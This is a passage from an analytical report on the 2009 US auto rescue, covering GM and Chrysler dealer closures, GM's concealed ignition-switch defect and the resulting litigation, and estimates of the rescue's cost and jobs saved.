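The special inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP) examined these decisions at the request of members of Congress. SIGTARP's *Factors Affecting the Decisions of General Motors and Chrysler* (2010) accepts that both companies had too many dealers but questions the speed and location of the closures. Almost half of the GM dealers on the list were in rural areas, where Toyota and Honda had few dealers. An expert from the Center for Automotive Research doubted that anyone would drive 80 miles to buy a Cadillac when other brands were closer. A former Chrysler deputy chief executive said that copying Toyota would be like "trying to turn our sons into daughters."

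The auto team later found some evidence to support its position. In August, after a Montana senator had complained, it calculated that the average drive to a GM dealer in Montana, one of the most rural states, would increase only from 21.9 to 24.6 miles. But it did not check whether distance predicts which brand people buy.

The team also did not estimate the job losses from GM's dealer closures until three weeks after it had rejected GM's plan. It then put them at about 43,000 in the short term and 26,000 in the long term. The short-term figure was roughly twice the number of jobs GM itself was cutting. This was a serious omission because preserving jobs in related industries was one of the stated purposes of the loans.

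No one closed the dealerships to achieve a particular saving, either. When Congress asked for figures, GM estimated that it would save $1.1 million per dealership closed, and Chrysler estimated $45,500. Most of GM's savings would come from paying dealers fewer incentives to sell cars, and the estimate assumed that GM's sales would double by 2014. One GM official told SIGTARP that closing any particular dealership usually saved "not one damn cent." Customers would also have paid for some of the expected benefit, because competition between nearby dealers kept prices down.

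The Treasury strongly disagreed with the audit, replying that without the rescue both companies would almost certainly have failed and hundreds of thousands of people would have lost their jobs. SIGTARP called this a false dilemma, since no one had said that a slower schedule would have destroyed either company. Bloom himself said that the team could have left any single part of the restructuring alone, but that sparing the dealers would not have fitted the president's call for "shared sacrifice." Ford, which could not use bankruptcy to speed up closures, was closing dealers at about the rate GM had first proposed.

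The inspector general's case is persuasive on the speed of the closures, but less so on whether to use the bankruptcy to close dealers at all. Dropping the same dealers later would have meant paying them off under state law, partly with public money. The team could have used the bankruptcy to close the weakest city dealers and left more of the rural ones open.

### Who chose the dealers?

The auto team demanded speed but let the companies choose which dealers to drop. GM said it had used objective tests, which a dealer at first failed if its performance score was below 70 or it had sold fewer than 50 new cars in 2008. But GM kept 355 of the 858 dealers that failed only on their score, and dropped two that had failed neither test. It had reasons for some of the exceptions, such as keeping rural customers or dealers owned by women and minorities, but it often wrote nothing down. When investigators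 asked for explanations, GM officials had to ask regional staff to reconstruct the reasons for decisions made months earlier.

One dealer had just moved into a new building that cost more than $2 million, and GM had sent the closure letter to the old address. GM reversed the closure. Another dealer appealed with nearly 300 letters and emails of support from the community, and GM rejected the appeal without recording why.

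Chrysler judged each market separately, and investigators found no case in which it had broken its own, admittedly subjective, criteria. It sometimes dropped a strong dealer because it planned to sell all three of its brands under one roof. In one market it closed the dealer with the highest sales because that dealer's rights to the Jeep brand prevented Chrysler from offering Jeeps at three other dealers.

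SIGTARP thought it understandable that the Treasury had let the companies set their own criteria, but criticized the Treasury for not checking how they applied them. The hands-off policy did cause harm here. The government had forced the companies to make thousands of quick decisions about other people's businesses, then took no responsibility for whether those decisions were made fairly.

### Congress steps in

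Dealers had influence in Congress because they had businesses in towns across the country. Jay Rockefeller, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's press release *Rockefeller Calls for Audit of General Motors and Chrysler Terminations* that even the dealers were confused about how the companies had chosen which dealerships to close. Other members of Congress wanted a law to reinstate all the closed dealerships. Democratic leaders settled on a compromise that gave dealers a right to binding arbitration, and Obama signed it on December 16, 2009, as part of a large spending bill.

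By the January deadline, 1,169 GM dealers and 418 Chrysler dealers had filed claims. Both companies concluded that fighting every case would waste money. In March 2010 GM offered to reinstate 666 dealers. It had intended to close 216 of them, and the other 450 had lost only some of their brands. Chrysler made offers to 50 dealers.

The inspector general took GM's offers as a sign that the closures had not been essential, because the company said it could support the larger network. But GM also said the economy had turned out better than it had expected, which weakens this evidence.

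Representative Darrell Issa said the audit showed the danger of "politically orchestrated bailouts", CBS News reported. The dealers' national association said in a statement (NADA, 2010) that it could not see how the cuts made "economic sense" for anyone, though its members had an obvious interest in stopping them. The audit supports Issa's worry that political appointees can make costly business decisions. It doesn't show that they favored their friends, because the auto team did not choose which dealers would close. The team relied on its consultants' theory in making a decision that members of both parties disliked.

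The clearest political pressure came afterward from Congress, which had never promised to be a passive shareholder. Its intervention gave dealers a hearing that Chrysler had denied them and made the companies reconsider business decisions that a court had already approved. Delphi's salaried retirees also had supporters in Congress, but they did not get their full pensions back. GM could often restore dealers' franchises at little cost, whereas someone would have had to pay to top up the retirees' pensions. Members of Congress would probably press for similar exceptions if a government closed parts of an AI company, especially where local employers depended on its services and keeping them running seemed inexpensive.

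## The ignition-switch defect that the restructuring missed

While the auto team was pressing GM to drop dealers, brands and factories, many GM customers were driving small cars whose ignition switches could turn off on the road. Some GM employees knew about the fault before the first of these cars went on sale in 2002. By 2004 people were dying in crashes where the airbags did not open. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, more than four years after the bankruptcy sale.

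### How a key could disable an airbag

A driver starts a car by turning the key from Off through Accessory, and a small spring-loaded plunger inside the switch should then hold the key in the Run position. GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque, or twisting force, to turn the key back to Accessory. A half-kilogram weight hanging 3 centimeters from the center of the switch would supply about that much.

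The plunger in the faulty switch was too short, so the key turned more easily than it should have. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn it. The key's design made the problem worse because the ring hung from a long slot and could slide to one side, where its weight had more leverage.

When the key slipped out of Run, the engine stopped and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes, which made the car harder to control. The module that controlled the airbags also lost power, so they might not deploy in a crash. The fault affected the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and four other models.

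### What GM's staff knew before the bankruptcy

Two documents provide most of the history. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate, and he delivered his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) in May of that year. The following year GM signed a statement of facts with federal prosecutors, who attached it to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Valukas's law firm already worked for GM and he helped represent the company in its agreement with the prosecutors. But GM had little reason to exaggerate its own failures, so its admissions are good evidence.

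In 2001 and early 2002, the switch's supplier found that early versions did not meet the torque requirement. Fixing this might have raised costs, delayed production and put pressure on other parts of the switch. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and let production go ahead. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accused Valukas of missing crucial facts. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* complained that he had not interviewed anyone about GM's 2001 decision to use the short plunger instead of a safer, longer one.

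Drivers complained almost as soon as the cars went on sale. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM admitted the problem publicly but said it did not affect safety. Its engineers had considered several repairs and rejected them as too slow, too expensive or incomplete. One, a change to the key, would have cost less than a dollar per car. But the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager thought that suddenly losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that GM should fix the problem whatever the cost.

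Some GM employees had understood since 2001 that switching off the ignition would disable the airbags. According to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), his summary for a Senate subcommittee, the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not know this. He argued that they debated the cost of a repair only because they did not realize the defect was a safety issue. Their ignorance explains much of the delay, but not all of it, because when GM sent dealers a bulletin about the problem in December 2005, a manager deliberately left out the word "stall" to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The bulletin offered an insert that made the key harder to knock out of place, but only about 430 customers received one.

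In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a longer plunger for new cars but kept the same part number, so nobody could tell the good switches from the bad ones without taking them apart. GM did nothing about the cars it had already sold. Investigators later could not understand why newer Cobalts had so few airbag failures, and DeGiorgio told them that the switch had not changed. He said he did not remember approving the new part (Fortune, 2014).

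People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt crash in Wisconsin in October 2006, a state trooper and a team from Indiana University each concluded that the switch had slipped and disabled the airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) notes that GM had the trooper's report in its files in 2007 but no engineer investigating the switches recalled seeing it until 2014.

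NHTSA came close to finding the fault that year. It asked GM about airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, and GM told an engineer to track such crashes. In November 2007 NHTSA decided against a formal investigation because the failure rate did not seem higher than in similar cars. According to CTV News, the agency later said GM had concealed critical information.

### During the bankruptcy and after it

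In May 2009, within weeks of the bankruptcy filing, the supplier of the airbag module reported on a Cobalt crash that had killed two people. The module had recorded the car's power as Off at one point during the crash, which the supplier gave as one of two possible reasons the airbags failed. The people who heard this at a meeting included a GM lawyer, a member of the group that investigated defects, and the engineer tracking the crashes. By June GM had decided to change the key for the 2010 Cobalt, a repair it had rejected in 2005, but owners of older cars kept their old keys and switches.

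New GM started business in July 2009 with a new chief executive and several new directors, but it handled the defect no better. By early 2011, its lawyers had noticed that several fatal crashes involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch. They arranged a meeting with the defect investigators that July, but the investigation made little progress over the next eight months.

In the spring of 2012, engineers examining wrecked cars at a salvage yard noticed how easily one of the keys turned. They sent someone to a bait shop for fishing scales to measure the force. In May a team returned with better instruments and confirmed that, in most of the cars it tested from model years 2003 to 2007, the key turned with less force than GM's specification required.

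Prosecutors concluded that GM knew by then that its cars had a safety defect. Regulations required it to tell NHTSA within five working days, but GM took about 20 months. Managers kept the defect out of the normal recall process while they looked for an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a complete explanation of why newer cars were unaffected. During that delay, in October 2012, GM staff gave NHTSA a presentation about how promptly the company dealt with safety problems.

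GM's investigators got their explanation from a lawyer who was suing the company. In April 2013 he showed DeGiorgio X-rays of an old and a new switch with plungers of different lengths. Two months later a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the airbag did not open. GM's recall committee met in December and asked for more study. According to NHTSA (2014), someone at GM had asked what the rush was. The committee approved a recall on January 31, 2014.

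Valukas described a company where warnings moved from committee to committee without anyone acting on them. He wrote, "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. These habits continued after the restructuring changed GM's owners and debts.

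### Deaths, injuries and penalties

The first recall, on February 7, 2014, covered about 700,000 vehicles. By March GM had expanded it to more than two million, and the worldwide total is usually given as 2.6 million.

Death counts vary widely. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, all in crashes where the switch might have kept a front airbag from opening. It also paid for a compensation fund run by Kenneth Feinberg, who had earlier overseen pay at companies rescued with TARP money. CNNMoney (2015) reported that the fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid out $594.5 million, with at least $1 million for each death. Fortune (2015) reported that the fund rejected 91 percent of the 4,343 claims.

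CBS News' *GM To Pay $900M To Settle Criminal Case Over Ignition Switches* reports at least 169 deaths. Courthouse News mentions an estimate of more than 300 that the Center for Auto Safety commissioned. The fund's number is the most useful because its staff reviewed the crashes one by one. But it is not a court finding, and it leaves out anyone whose family never applied.

GM paid a $35 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), which settled the agency's claims about the late recall. In September 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million to end the criminal case, and on the same day it announced a $575 million settlement of many civil lawsuits. These payments and the compensation fund total about $2.1 billion. Changing the key during production of all 2.6 million recalled cars would have cost less than $2.6 million, although it would not have prevented every shutoff.

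Prosecutors charged GM with hiding the defect from its regulator and with wire fraud. They had to rely on general criminal laws because Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect. The fraud charge involved used cars that dealers had sold with GM's assurance that the ignition had been checked. About 800 people bought one with the faulty switch.

The prosecutors agreed to drop both charges after three years if GM met the terms of the agreement. The agreement let the company avoid a trial but did not protect individual employees. PBS reported that two Democratic senators, Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, criticized it.

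Even this agreement preserved the division between Old GM and New GM. The charges covered only the period from the spring of 2012 onward, when New GM was running the business. In the criminal case, New GM admitted what had happened before the sale but did not accept responsibility for it, so it could still use the bankruptcy as a defense against car owners.

### Could New GM leave the claims behind?

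New GM had bought the business free and clear of liabilities, except for 15 categories that it agreed to accept. These included accidents after the sale, written warranties, and claims under state "lemon laws", which help buyers whose cars a manufacturer has repeatedly failed to fix.

After the recall, many owners sued because their cars had lost value, as did people who had been hurt before the sale. New GM asked the bankruptcy court to block these cases. The claims for lost value alone were estimated at $7 billion to $10 billion.

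Judge Gerber, who had approved the sale in 2009, ruled in 2015 that Old GM should have notified the owners of affected cars directly, but he still blocked most of their claims. Other people had made the same objections to the free-and-clear order in 2009 and lost, so he thought these owners would have lost too.

The appeals court disagreed in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016).

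| Claims against New GM | Did the sale order cover them? | Result in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents before the sale caused by the switch | Yes | Could go ahead, because Old GM had not properly notified these people |
| Lost value of cars with the faulty switch | Yes | Could go ahead for the same reason |
| New GM's own conduct after the sale | No | Could go ahead |
| People who bought used Old GM cars after the sale | No | Could go ahead |
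| Other defects | Yes | Returned to the bankruptcy court, which had not decided whether Old GM knew of them |

The court started from the constitutional rule that people must get notice and a chance to object before they lose a legal claim. A newspaper announcement is enough for people a bankrupt company cannot identify. If the company knows about a claim, or would discover it with reasonable care, it must directly contact the person who holds it. Old GM knew that some of its cars were stalling and that airbags were failing. Federal law also required it to keep the names and addresses of the first buyers of its cars, so it could have written to many of the people affected.

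New GM replied that the claims were uncertain in 2009 because nobody had yet revealed the defect. But Old GM could have revealed it at any time, and the judges refused to reward a company for hiding what it owed. They also did not think Old GM's staff had to be sure of the cause, so the court could find that Old GM knew enough in 2009, even though prosecutors dated GM's knowledge of the safety defect from 2012.

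Whether a letter to owners would have changed anything was harder to decide. The appeals judges pointed out that the sale was also a negotiation, though Gerber had treated it as a legal question. State attorneys general had persuaded New GM to accept lemon-law claims without citing any law that required it to, and car owners with billions of dollars in claims might have won something similar. New GM needed its customers' trust, its majority owner, the government, had reasons to care about them, and each day of delay would have cost more than $125 million. The court wrote that due process applies "even in a company's moment of crisis," and it refused to enforce the sale order against the owners because it could not be confident that the order would have been the same if they had been notified.

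The judges admitted that nobody can know what the owners would have won. But the dispute over Delphi's pensions had shown that the judges' view of the bargaining is realistic. The car owners were in an even weaker position than Delphi's salaried retirees, because GM's silence kept the owners from knowing they had anything to bargain over.

In a petition to the Supreme Court, General Motors (2017) argued that a seller's failure to notify people should not expose a good-faith buyer to enormous liability. This concern is reasonable for outside buyers, who would pay less for a bankrupt business if hidden claims might come with it. It is less persuasive for New GM, which had taken over the same business and many of the same employees, including some who knew about the crashes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

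The American Bankruptcy Institute noted that the 2016 ruling allowed the lawsuits to proceed but did not decide whether New GM was liable for Old GM's conduct. Owners still had to prove their cases. According to Fortune (2016), plaintiffs dropped one test case during its trial and GM won two others. GM settled the last two federal test cases that September.

### Why the new owner did not find it

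The Treasury's review of GM was financial and did not uncover the ignition-switch defect. Replacing Rick Wagoner and some of the directors did not uncover it either, because the engineers, investigators and lawyers who knew most about the switch worked several levels below him. Insurance Journal (2014) reported Valukas's finding that top executives knew few details about the defect.

After the sale, the Treasury kept to its hands-off rule. Safety was the job of NHTSA, which is part of the Department of Transportation. This division of work made sense, but it meant that the Treasury, which had the most power over GM, was not looking for defects, and NHTSA depended heavily on what GM told it.

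The restructuring wasn't designed to find faulty parts, and NHTSA's specialists had also missed this one, so it would be unfair to blame the auto team for missing it. The team also had little time, because the whole bankruptcy sale took 40 days. Valukas needed more than ten weeks to investigate this one defect after GM had already announced it, and his staff interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents.

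Still, the defect was also a financial problem. Bankruptcy is supposed to identify the people a company owes money to, and Old GM had left out claims that lawyers later valued in the billions. The auto team could have asked GM for a list of fatal crashes it was investigating. The list might have included the Cobalt crashes, since a GM engineer had been tracking them for two years. But the free-and-clear sale gave the buyer less reason to ask, because most of the claims it failed to discover would stay with Old GM.

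A government that took over an AI company because its systems were dangerous would at least know to look for a safety problem. But new owners and executives could not solve it alone if the people who trained and tested the systems kept ignoring or hiding bad results. The government would need technical investigators who could read internal records and talk to junior staff without going through their managers.

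### What changed in 2014 and 2015

GM's own response was much closer to a safety restructuring. DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* reports that 15 employees left and GM disciplined another five. The company also reorganized its engineering division, appointed a vice president for safety and planned a board committee on risk, according to GoAuto's *‘Incompetence and neglect’ at GM over recall crisis*.

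The agreement with prosecutors added an outside monitor for three years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company* names him as Bart Schwartz, a former federal prosecutor who took the job in October 2015. He was to examine four things:

- whether GM corrected its earlier public statements about safety;
- whether engineering evidence from lawsuits reached the people who decided on recalls;
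- whether GM followed its own recall process;
- how it dealt with known defects in the used cars it certified.

Schwartz could read company documents, interview employees, attend relevant meetings and receive anonymous tips. This gave him far more access to safety information than the Treasury had sought as GM's owner. GM had to adopt his recommendations unless prosecutors excused it. But he had no authority over engineering or new products, and he could not review whether GM's decision about a particular recall was right. NHTSA remained responsible for those safety questions.

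The monitor's tasks were well chosen, because GM's lawyers had known about the crashes for years before the company recalled the cars. His effect is harder to judge. GM issued more than 60 recalls between February and October 2014, a year before he started, covering over 25 million vehicles in the United States for many different defects. Public exposure had therefore already made the company much more willing to recall its cars.

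The government never tried to close GM over the switch. In 2009, it had let a court sale wipe out GM's shareholders because the company could not pay its debts. When New GM admitted hiding a deadly defect, its shareholders kept their shares and the company continued to make cars.

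## What the rescue cost and what it saved

The Treasury sold its last GM shares on December 9, 2013, two months before GM announced the first ignition-switch recall. A year later, the Treasury sold its remaining stake in Ally Financial, formerly GMAC, ending the auto rescue. According to F&I and Showroom's *Government Loses $9.26 Billion on Auto Bailout* (2014), the Treasury had paid out $79.7 billion and recovered $70.4 billion, a cash loss of about $9.3 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) puts the cost at $12 billion. Whether the rescue was worth either sum depends on what would have happened to the two carmakers without the money, which is still disputed.

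### The public accounts

The Treasury lost more on GM than on the program as a whole, because it made a profit on GMAC. Most of the company figures below come from ProPublica's *Automotive Industry Financing Program*.

| Recipient | Paid out ($bn) | Returned ($bn) | Gain or loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 50.7 | 39.4 | −11.3 |
| Chrysler | 10.7 | 9.5 | −1.2 |
| GMAC | 16.3 | 19.3 | +3.1 |
| Chrysler Financial | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
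| Suppliers | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Whole program | 79.7 | 70.4 | −9.3 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding and a few small payments.)

Nygaard gives the GM loss as both $10.5 billion and $11.3 billion. When the Treasury sold its last shares, it had recovered $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put into the company, which left it $10.5 billion short. It also had an $826 million claim on Old GM. It wrote this off in March 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxpayers' bill for GM bailout* (2014), and the loss rose to $11.3 billion. The higher figure is the better one, since the Treasury had nothing left to collect. (The special inspector general for TARP reported $11.2 billion. The Fiscal Times' *GM Bailout Cost the U.S. $11.2 Billion* (2014) also gives a slightly lower starting figure, $10.3 billion.)

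ProPublica's total for GM is larger than $49.5 billion, apparently because it includes the $0.4 billion warranty loan and about $0.9 billion that other accounts list under GMAC. That $0.9 billion would also explain why GMAC's total here is $16.3 billion instead of the usual $17.2 billion. The loss on GM is $11.3 billion either way.

Estimates of the Chrysler loss vary more. The Treasury reported that Chrysler had returned $11.2 billion of $12.5 billion, which suggests a loss of $1.3 billion. But Goolsbee and Krueger note that the $11.2 billion includes interest and canceled commitments, money the Treasury had promised but never paid out. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the special inspector general put the loss at $2.9 billion. This figure is higher probably because it did not count interest as repayment.

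The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the cost is higher than the cash loss partly because it includes the interest the government pays to borrow. For every $100 the Treasury invested in GMAC, it got back roughly $114 about five years later. If the government borrowed that $100 at 2 percent interest, it would owe about $110 by then, so its gain after interest would be about $4 rather than $14. The Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2020) describes a similar adjustment using interest rates on government debt. On this basis, the two finance companies together earned taxpayers only about $1 billion.

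Even the $12 billion does not include the extra return a private investor would have demanded for taking such a risk. In September 2009 the budget office expected the auto rescue to lose $40 billion, and in January 2011 it still expected a loss of $19 billion. A figure closer to $40 billion is a better basis for judging the original decision, because Obama's advisers could not know that the economy and the companies would do so well. The totals also leave out Canada's contribution and the tax benefits that New GM kept.

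Taxpayers did better on TARP's support for banks. Its main bank program bought $205 billion of shares in 707 financial institutions and made a net gain of $16 billion, even though its terms were much milder than GM's. But the carmakers were in worse condition than the banks, so milder terms would not necessarily have earned more from them.

### Why the remaining GM shares had to reach $54

Most of the Treasury's loss on GM came from common shares. In November 2010 it sold about 409 million of them at $33 each, raising $13.5 billion. It needed $44.59 a share to be on course to recover all its money, so it fell short by $11.59 a share, or about $4.7 billion in total.

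The Treasury had 500 million shares left. To break even, it now had to sell them for an average of about $54 each, the original $44.59 plus $9.48 to make up for the first sale. It sold them between December 2012 and December 2013, and Nygaard's totals imply an average price of about $31. The Treasury received $29.2 billion for all its common shares, $11.3 billion less than the $40.5 billion it needed.

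The Congressional Oversight Panel complained that by selling below the break-even price in 2010, the Treasury had "locked in" a loss of billions of dollars. This was true, but the Treasury would have lost more if it had skipped that sale and sold everything at the later average price, which was slightly lower. It might have done better by waiting beyond 2013, but then it would have been a major owner of GM during the ignition-switch scandal.

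### Counting the jobs

Estimates of the jobs at risk ranged from 300,000 to 3.3 million, largely because their authors imagined different disasters.

In December 2008, Robert Scott of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, published the highest estimate, that up to 3.3 million jobs could disappear if one or more of the American carmakers shut down. That figure was not for GM and Chrysler alone. A month earlier, the Center for Automotive Research had estimated that 2.5 million to 3 million jobs would disappear in the first year if the three Detroit companies lost between half and all of their American capacity. The center has done other research for the trade associations of carmakers, suppliers and dealers.

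Obama's economists thought these numbers were too high, because someone would have used at least some of the failed companies' factories and equipment. But Goolsbee and Krueger were confident that a collapse of both GM and Chrysler would immediately eliminate 500,000 to 1 million jobs. They have not published a detailed model behind this estimate or their figure of 300,000 for Chrysler alone. The U.S. Treasury later said publicly that a collapse would have eliminated one million jobs.

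| Estimate by | Assumed event | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Policy Institute, 2008 | One or more carmakers shut down | Up to 3.3 million |
| Center for Automotive Research, 2008 | GM, Ford and Chrysler lose 50 to 100 percent of their capacity | 2.5 to 3 million in the first year |
| Bush White House, 2008 | The carmakers collapse | About 1.1 million |
| Goolsbee and Krueger, 2009 | GM and Chrysler both collapse | 500,000 to 1 million |
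| Goolsbee and Krueger, 2009 | Chrysler alone collapses | About 300,000 |

The Center for Automotive Research made the most detailed attempt to measure what the rescue had saved. In May 2009 it used a commercial model of the American economy to compare quick section 363 sales for GM and Chrysler with a long, disorderly bankruptcy ending in liquidation. Its *The Impact on the U.S. Economy of the Successful Automaker Bankruptcies* (2010) repeated the comparison with actual economic data for 2009 and most of 2010.

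| | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost after quick sales | 193,000 | 171,000 |
| Jobs lost after liquidation | 1,329,000 | 486,000 |
| Jobs saved | 1,136,000 | 314,000 |
| Benefit to public budgets | $21.6 billion | $7.0 billion |

The last row combines lower spending on benefits with higher income taxes and Social Security contributions. The two-year total of $28.6 billion is more than twice the Congressional Budget Office's final figure for the cost of the rescue. If the alternative was liquidation, the rescue probably paid for itself. It may also have spared the federal pension insurer tens of billions of dollars in obligations, which Goolsbee and Krueger considered separately.

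The number of jobs saved fell by almost three-quarters in the second year. In other words, the center's own model predicted that the economy would recover from most of the damage fairly quickly. The rescue's main benefit was avoiding a terrible year in the middle of a recession, and it would be wrong to add the two years together and call the total 1.45 million jobs, because some of the same jobs appear in both. (Time (2014) cites a later estimate from the center of 1.2 million jobs saved.)

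The center also assumed that the government would not respond to the collapse with new spending or tax cuts. This isolated the industry's importance but probably made the estimated losses too high, because a real government would probably have done something for a million newly unemployed people. The model also assumed that businesses could recover at their usual speed, which the center considered too optimistic while credit was scarce. That assumption would make the estimated losses too low.

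In May 2009 the center predicted that 63,000 jobs would disappear that year if the quick sales succeeded. It later used new data to raise that estimate to 193,000. Nobody can check the liquidation estimate the same way, because the companies were not liquidated.

One of the center's simpler calculations shows how easily an estimate can overstate the rescue's benefits. New GM sold about a million vehicles in the second half of 2009. The center assumed that one worker made 12.5 vehicles and concluded that up to 80,000 car-making jobs would have disappeared without the rescue. That figure treats every one of those sales as lost to American workers, though many buyers would have chosen a Ford or a Toyota built in the United States.

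The cost per job depends heavily on what would have happened without the rescue. If the rescue saved 1.14 million jobs for a year, $12 billion comes to about $10,500 per job. If it saved 500,000, the cost was $24,000 per job. If another kind of bankruptcy would have kept most of the factories open, and the rescue saved only 100,000 jobs, the cost was $120,000 per job.

### Could an ordinary bankruptcy have worked?

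The law professor Todd Zywicki believes a less intrusive approach could have saved GM. In *The Chrysler and General Motors Bankruptcies* (2019), he distinguishes companies with too much debt from companies whose workers and factories would be more valuable elsewhere. He thinks GM clearly belonged to the first group but is less sure about Chrysler. He argues that in normal times, lenders would have financed GM's bankruptcy because the smaller company that came out of it could have repaid them.

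Zywicki accepts that the financial crisis may have made private loans impossible to get. In that case, he says, the government should have solved only the credit problem. It could have made a limited DIP loan or guaranteed a private one, then let the court restructure the companies under the usual rules. Mitt Romney, later the Republican candidate for president, had proposed something similar in November 2008, with government backing for both the loans and the warranties.

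Zywicki argues that the government used the companies' need for credit to pursue political goals, such as protecting the union and promoting small cars. Goolsbee and Krueger think the administration mostly avoided political meddling, but they acknowledge exceptions. For example, the administration blocked GM's plan to move its headquarters from Detroit to a nearby suburb, and its funding conditions limited the companies' ability to move work from American plants to other countries.

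In 2012 Zywicki and James Sherk estimated for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that favorable treatment of the UAW had cost $26.5 billion, more than the $23 billion taxpayers were then expected to lose on the entire rescue. They compared the UAW's treatment with that of unions in similar bankruptcies, particularly at airlines. Their estimate included the money and shares for the VEBA, whose treatment the lenders had challenged in court, and the wages of existing workers, who took no pay cut. Rattner later said the auto team should have asked the UAW to do "a bit more."

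Rattner's admission is good evidence that the government could have struck a cheaper deal. The $26.5 billion figure is less certain, because it depends on what the union would have accepted elsewhere. Taxpayers also might not have received all of the savings. Lower wages would have made the new companies more valuable, but the Treasury owned only part of each.

Goolsbee and Krueger reply to critics of the rescue that private funding "simply did not exist" in early 2009. The Congressional Oversight Panel gives reasons to believe them. Banks had become reluctant to lend across borders after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and foreign governments' investment funds had recently lost money on American companies. Abu Dhabi's fund, for example, put $7.5 billion into Citigroup in November 2007, and Citigroup's share price collapsed over the following year. The panel doubted that private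 investors could have bought both carmakers whole.

Zywicki says there is little evidence about private lending apart from the "self-serving testimony" of government officials. This is too dismissive, since the panel reports that many people who knew the markets agreed with those officials, and GM had failed to find another lender. Zywicki allows for public loans, though, so Goolsbee and Krueger's reply does not fully answer him. It shows that the government had to provide or at least guarantee the money, but not that it had to set all the terms it did.

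A longer bankruptcy case could easily have cost as much as a tougher deal saved. At up to $2 billion a month, another year in court could have cost $24 billion, nearly as much as Zywicki and Sherk's estimate of the subsidy to the union. A loan guarantee would not have avoided this risk, because the public would still have had to pay if the borrower failed.

The best alternative was probably also a quick sale with public money, but with a fairer auction and larger concessions from the union. It might have saved about as many jobs and cost taxpayers several billion dollars less. It would have carried some risk of a strike, though Zywicki could find no comparable case in which workers had forced a company into liquidation by striking over pay cuts. Most of the rescue's benefit therefore came from the government providing money quickly, and its choices of owners, products and pay mattered much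 less to the number of jobs saved.

### How much was restructuring, and how much was luck?

In the second quarter of 2014, Americans were buying cars at a rate of 16.5 million a year, compared with about 9.5 million in 2009. Chrysler's share of the market had risen from 8.8 percent to 12.3 percent. The table shows how many vehicles Chrysler would have sold in a year with each combination of market size and share.

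| Chrysler's market share | Total market of 9.5 million | Total market of 16.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (2009) | 0.84 million | 1.45 million |
| 12.3% (2014) | 1.17 million | 2.03 million |

The larger market alone would have added about 600,000 sales, and the larger share alone about 300,000. Without the rebound, Chrysler would have needed to gain 12.4 points of market share, which would have brought it to about 21 percent. Its share had never been much above 15 percent from 1961 to 2008.

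The law professor Douglas Baird suggested that the sale to Fiat was a way to let Chrysler fail slowly over several years while Fiat took over some of its factories and dealers. Sales were strong, so nobody found out whether this would have happened. Still, a restructuring can become a gradual shutdown if the new company fails, which gives workers and customers more time to adjust than an immediate shutdown would.

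Without the restructuring, GM would probably still have been losing money in 2012, because even then Americans bought too few vehicles for it to break even at its old costs. New GM had a much lower break-even point and made a profit in 2010. Better sales then made its survival much more secure.

The rebound in car sales was partly predictable. Goolsbee and Krueger built a statistical model from quarterly car sales between 1977 and 2007. It used economic growth, unemployment, population growth, gasoline prices and banks' willingness to lend, and explained 72 percent of the variation in sales. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with about 1.15 million fewer sales a year. When they applied the model to later years, it predicted the collapse and most of the recovery. But by the end of 2014, annual sales were running 1.8 million above its prediction, perhaps because people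 were replacing old cars they had kept through the recession.

Their model put normal sales at about 15.6 million a year, close to what Obama's economists had expected in 2009. Cars sold surprisingly well in a weak economy. In early 2009 the forecasting firm Macroeconomic Advisers had predicted a strong recovery and sales of 15.4 million in 2013. The economy did worse than the firm had predicted, but sales still reached 15.5 million.

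The rescue may have contributed to the recovery, which helped the carmakers in turn. In the five years after the recession, carmaking and dealerships provided 6 percent of the country's net new jobs, three times the industry's share of total employment. But that figure includes jobs at Ford, Toyota and other companies, some of which would have expanded more if GM and Chrysler had closed.

The two companies also seem to have improved their cars. Until 2010, buyers of new GM and Chrysler vehicles reported more problems in surveys than other buyers did, but from 2011 their complaints were about average. A wave of recalls in 2014 raised new doubts, particularly about GM, which had concealed a switch defect for years. Surveys of recent buyers could not have revealed that defect.

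The government's preference for small cars probably contributed little to the recovery. Zywicki points out that the companies recovered by selling larger, more expensive vehicles, which could cover Detroit's high labor costs. Cheap gasoline and low interest rates helped. In 2016 GM sold about 574,000 Chevrolet Silverado pickups and fewer than 25,000 Chevrolet Volts, its plug-in hybrid. GM therefore benefited from the Treasury's decision not to run the company, because managers could respond to what customers wanted.

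### The cost of expecting another rescue

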